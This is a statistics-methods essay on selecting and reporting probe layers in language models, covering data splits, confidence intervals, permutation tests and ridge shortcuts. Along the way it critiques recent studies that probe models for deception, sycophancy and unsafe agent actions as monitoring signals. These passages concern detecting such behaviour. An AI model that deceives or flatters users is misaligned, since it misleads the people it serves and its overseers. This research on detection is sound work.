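Suppose a researcher probes a 48-layer model with a width of 4,096 for a yes/no property. The 2,000 labelled items come from 200 sentence templates, each with five "yes" and five "no" items, and no two templates share the words that fill them. The researcher randomly assigns whole templates to three sets.

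| Set | Size | Use it to | Don't use it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 100 templates, 1,000 items | Standardise activations, tune the penalty and train a probe at each layer | Report how well a layer does |
| Choosing | 40 templates, 400 items | Choose the layer and other settings, such as which token to probe | Report the chosen layer's score |
| Estimating | 60 templates, 600 items | Report the chosen layer's score and its lead over the last layer | Change any earlier choice |

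If two layers disagree on 10% of items, a gap of less than about three points on the set used to choose the layer could easily be due to chance. The researcher will probably find a good layer with this set but can't claim it is the best one.

Suppose the chosen layer has an accuracy of 0.80 on the estimating set, and the probe's errors on two items from the same template correlate at 0.1. The 600 items then estimate accuracy about as precisely as 316 independent items would, and the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 0.044. Ignoring the templates would narrow it to ± 0.032.

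A single paired test is enough to compare the chosen layer with the last one, because the layer was chosen on other data. If the two layers disagree on 10% of items and the items are independent, this test has 80% power to detect a true gap of about 3.6 points. If the disagreements cluster within templates, the same power requires a larger gap.

The researcher can also score all 48 layers on the estimating set and plot the curve. If layer 25 then beats the chosen layer 21, the paper's result is still layer 21's score. The researcher can retrain the chosen layer's probe on the fitting and choosing sets together, as long as they decide to do so beforehand. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes for upcoming story events, states that it did not retrain in this way.

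Nested cross-validation would use every item for testing. Under the same assumptions, the standard error would fall from 2.3 points to about 1.2, though this estimate is slightly too low because the folds share training data. With a fixed penalty and five outer and five inner folds, it takes 1,205 probe fits instead of 48. I would use it when templates are scarce. Its score describes the selection procedure rather than any one layer, so I would use the three-way division when the paper needs one named layer for further tests.

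*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trains a ridge probe at every layer and combines the probes' outputs with a logistic regression, so it doesn't need to choose a layer. Nested cross-validation keeps test items out of both steps. The resulting score is a fair measure of the whole network but can't support a claim about any one layer.

### The cost of shuffling

For a 48-layer model, a permutation null with 100 shuffles requires 4,800 refits, one per layer and shuffle. If the researcher tunes the penalty by trying ten values in five folds, the test requires repeating that tuning in every shuffle, so each refit becomes 51 fits and the total rises to 244,800. *Radiomic Features of MRI Subcompartments Associate with Angiogenic and Inflammatory Transcriptomic Programs*, a study of brain tumours, repeated its entire nested analysis, including feature selection, in each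 of 1,000 shuffles. However, its p-value formula doesn't add one to the counts, so it can return zero, which isn't a possible p-value for a valid permutation test.

Ridge probes, which use least squares with an L2 penalty, are much cheaper to shuffle. After centring, their predictions for new items are

X_new Xᵀ (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ y,

where X holds the fitting activations, X_new the new ones and y the fitting labels. Everything to the left of y depends only on the activations and the penalty λ. The researcher can therefore compute that matrix once per layer and multiply it by all 100 shuffled label vectors. In the example, XXᵀ takes about four billion multiplications per layer, and each shuffle adds only 600,000 to predict the estimating set.

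Trying more penalties also takes little extra computation, because one singular value decomposition of the activations gives the solution for every value of λ (*Ridge Regularization*, 2020). The tuned analysis needs one decomposition for each of the five folds and one for the full fitting set, for a total of 288 over 48 layers.

Cross-validation has a shortcut of its own. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a ridge probe's error on item i, had it not trained on that item, is

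error when trained on all items / (1 − hᵢ),

where hᵢ measures how strongly the item's own label affects its prediction. Suppose an item has the label +1, the full probe predicts 0.4, and hᵢ is 0.5. The error of 0.6 becomes 1.2, so the held-out prediction is −0.2, on the wrong side of zero. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) adds that if the researcher centred the activations instead of including a constant in the model, the divisor is 1 − hᵢ − 1/n.

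Leaving out single items isn't enough when they come from templates. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, describes a version for whole groups. Let H be the matrix that turns the labels into the full probe's predictions, and H_g the block of H for group g. The held-out errors for that group are

(I − H_g)⁻¹ × the group's errors when trained on all items.

For a template with ten items, the researcher solves a 10 × 10 system instead of training a new probe. Treder found this method up to 10,000 times faster than retraining, depending on the ratio of features to samples. For least-squares probes, it gives the same predictions as retraining, and the researcher can reuse H for every shuffle.

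Logistic regression has no equally simple shortcut, because its predictions aren't a fixed matrix times the labels. *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) proposes replacing it with a ridge classifier built on leave-one-out predictions. A researcher who uses ridge for the shuffled probes should use it for the real curve too, since shuffled ridge probes don't show how a logistic probe behaves by chance.

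### The figure and its caption

A reader should be able to find the following in the figure or its caption:

- the score at every layer tested, and whether layer 0 is the embedding layer or the first transformer layer
- the selected layer, the data and rule that selected it, and how the rule breaks ties
- an interval for the claim itself, such as the lead over the last layer
- a null or baseline curve, with the method that produced it
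- the number of items in each set and class, the number of independent groups, and the number of dimensions the probe received
- the preprocessing, including the token or average used and any standardisation or PCA
- the range of penalties and the rule for choosing among them
- what changed from one random seed to the next.

For the example design, with invented results, a caption could read:

> The curve shows the accuracy of ridge probes at layers 1–48 (embeddings excluded; width 4,096) on 600 items from 60 unseen templates, with half the items labelled "yes". The marker shows layer 21, which had the highest accuracy of the 48 layers on a separate 400 items; ties go to the earlier layer. It scores 4.0 points higher than layer 48 (95% interval 1.5 to 6.5, from resampling templates). The grey line shows the level that the highest score on the curve exceeds in 5% of 100 within-template label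 shuffles. The dashed line shows the mean of ten random twins. We trained the probes on final-token activations from 1,000 items, standardised on those items, and tuned the penalty at each layer from 10⁻³ to 10⁶ by five-fold cross-validation over templates. Seeds affect only the shuffles and the twins.

Class sizes matter because a large dataset can contain very few examples of one class. *PRISM* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, to select a layer for detecting unsafe actions by AI agents. For Qwen the selected layer scored 96.9%, but the data contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. Missing one of them would have lowered the score to about 72%. The paper reports this, marks the selected layer on a plot of all layers, and warns that the scores don't account for choosing the best of many.

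A paper can show a shuffled null and a baseline on the same plot. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a 70-billion-parameter model for features of prompts that lead to an unusual kind of response. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, and from layer 16 it beat all 200 shuffles. A probe on a small model that never gave such responses reached 0.72, so much of the signal was probably in the prompts. The paper reports a margin of 14 points over this baseline, but that figure compares the large model's peak with the small model's deepest probed layer. It would be fairer to compare each model's best layer, chosen on other data.

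A paper should also define depth. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) numbers the layers from 0 and divides each layer's number by the number of layers minus one, which puts the last layer at 1. Dividing by the number of layers instead would put the last layer of a 12-layer model at 0.92. The paper's main curves use only five evenly spaced depths, and it doesn't interpret agreement between models more finely than that. On such a grid, two models can peak at the same depth even if their true peaks are almost a quarter of the network apart.

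Error bars are easy to misread when a paper doesn't say what varied. The reporting checklist in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes a question about whether they are "suitably and correctly defined", but readers can't learn what varied from a "yes". *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of ten training runs at each layer. This standard deviation measures how much the score varies between training runs, but not how much it would change with new test images.

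### How recent papers choose their layers

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They ran five-fold cross-validation on the training data at all 32 layers, kept matched pairs of examples together, and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. They then evaluated the probes on other datasets, so the choice of layer can't inflate those scores.

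Their claims about location are weaker. The rule selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes, and they concluded that more complex behaviours are best detected in later layers. But the AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the deception probe would have done almost equally well at layer 19 or 20. The curve doesn't show that layer 12 is special, only that deception is already easy to detect by layer 11.

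A saturated selection score also can't show which layer will work best on harder data. On a role-playing test, the best of their five deception probes had an AUROC of only 0.706. They used a mean-difference probe to choose the layer, then used the same layer for logistic probes, which they acknowledge slightly favours the mean-difference probes.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also chose their layer by five-fold cross-validation on training data and tested the probes on separate conversations. They used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Their published curve peaks at layer 30, and they explain that they chose layer 31 based on an earlier run. The curve falls slowly after its peak, so the difference probably matters little, but without the explanation readers couldn't have worked out why layer 31 was used.

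Some of their error bars are 95% intervals from three training runs. These intervals don't account for variation in the test items, which matters because the smallest test set has only 86 items. For an AUROC of 0.95, sampling 86 items alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Bajwa and Poesio found that high stakes were best detected at 62.5% of the model's depth, compared with 38.75% in the study by McKenzie and colleagues. They suggest that larger models may develop the concept earlier. However, one study used AUROC and a mean-difference probe, while the other used accuracy and a logistic probe. The studies also included different tokens. The two depths therefore don't support a comparison between the models.

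According to Bajwa and Poesio, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used layer 22 for their deception probes on the same 70-billion-parameter model. Von Klinski and colleagues say that selecting a layer on separate role-play data matches the original procedure. Data used to select the layer can't also provide an independent score. Bajwa and Poesio quote an AUROC of 0.964 for the original probe on 742 role-play examples. If these were also the selection data, the excess estimated from the formula for selection inflation is only about half a point, even for a search over all 80 layers with highly correlated errors.

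*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chooses layers by how well probes transfer between domains, which addresses the weakness of choosing them on data similar to the training data. It reports results for each model's best-performing layer, so a fair estimate of those scores would need data not used to choose the layer.

Reporting both the selection score and the final score shows readers how much the score dropped. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reported both for 12 models. The final score was lower than the selection score in nine of them, and the largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236. Selection inflation would produce drops like these, but so would ordinary noise, and nine out of 12 is not strong evidence of a general decline.

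### Does an exploratory sweep need correction?

Researchers run an exploratory sweep to find layers worth studying, and a confirmatory sweep to test a claim they fixed beforehand. The argument against correcting an exploratory sweep for multiple comparisons is that a false lead wastes one follow-up experiment, while a real signal that misses a strict threshold may never be studied again. It is also unclear which comparisons a correction should cover when researchers have tried several tokens, properties and models as well as layers.

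One reason to correct for multiple comparisons is that the follow-up often never happens, and other papers cite the exploratory peak as a finding. Correction can also sacrifice little statistical power, since the max-statistic test barely raises the threshold when layers are highly correlated.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced a model's activations one layer at a time to find where the model uses demographic information. It corrected for picking the strongest of 32 layers and for related items, and reports that omitting these corrections would have produced three wrong localisations. However, failing a corrected test only leaves a localisation unsupported; it doesn't show that the localisation is wrong. The paper also says that most of the layers it did find came from the sweep and should be tested in a second model.

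I think an uncorrected sweep is acceptable if the paper shows every layer, labels the sweep exploratory, and bases its claims on new data. If the claims rest on the sweep data, the researcher should correct for the search across layers.

*Before the Choice* (2026), which studies whether language models represent a decision before making it, bases its confirmatory verdict only on a locked test set. A probe must beat each of four baselines, with a 95% interval for the difference that lies above zero. Further tests use the same layer. The four comparisons need no correction for multiple comparisons because the probe must pass all of them, and extra conditions make a false success less likely.

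Many analyses fall between exploratory and confirmatory. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers chose an onset rule of two consecutive depths before running a fine sweep, but after seeing coarse results from the same generated answers. They couldn't have fitted the rule to the fine curve, but the coarse results could have influenced their choice. They report this order of events so readers can discount the result accordingly.

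### One layer or all of them?

Fixing one layer in advance removes selection inflation and leaves more data for estimating the score. Sadeghi and Becker did this, and their chosen layer did almost as well as the best one. They also repeated their main test at ten depths, and the prediction about probing and steering directions held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. For a claim of this kind, agreement across so many combinations is more useful than finding the best layer.

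But a fixed layer can suit one method and not another. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) inserted signals into a model's activations and measured how often a probe and the model could locate them. At one shared setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. With an insertion setting selected for the model's answers, the model reached 89.6%. The shared setting alone could have suggested that the model was poor at the task. The researchers also disclose that they chose their main fixed setting after examining the sweep, so that setting lacks the main advantage of one chosen in advance.

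*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) calls reporting only each model's peak "opportunistic". In one of its tests, two grammatical contrasts peaked at different layers in all 13 models. The paper instead reports the share of layers with a significant effect in the predicted direction. This share describes a broad effect well, but it grows with the number of test items and can make a narrow effect look negligible. For effects confined to a few layers, the paper reports the largest significant value.

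If earlier work suggests a suitable layer, I would use that layer for the primary analysis and run the full sweep as a secondary one. For a new property or an unfamiliar architecture, there is little basis for fixing a layer in advance, so it is safer to search all of them on a separate choosing set.
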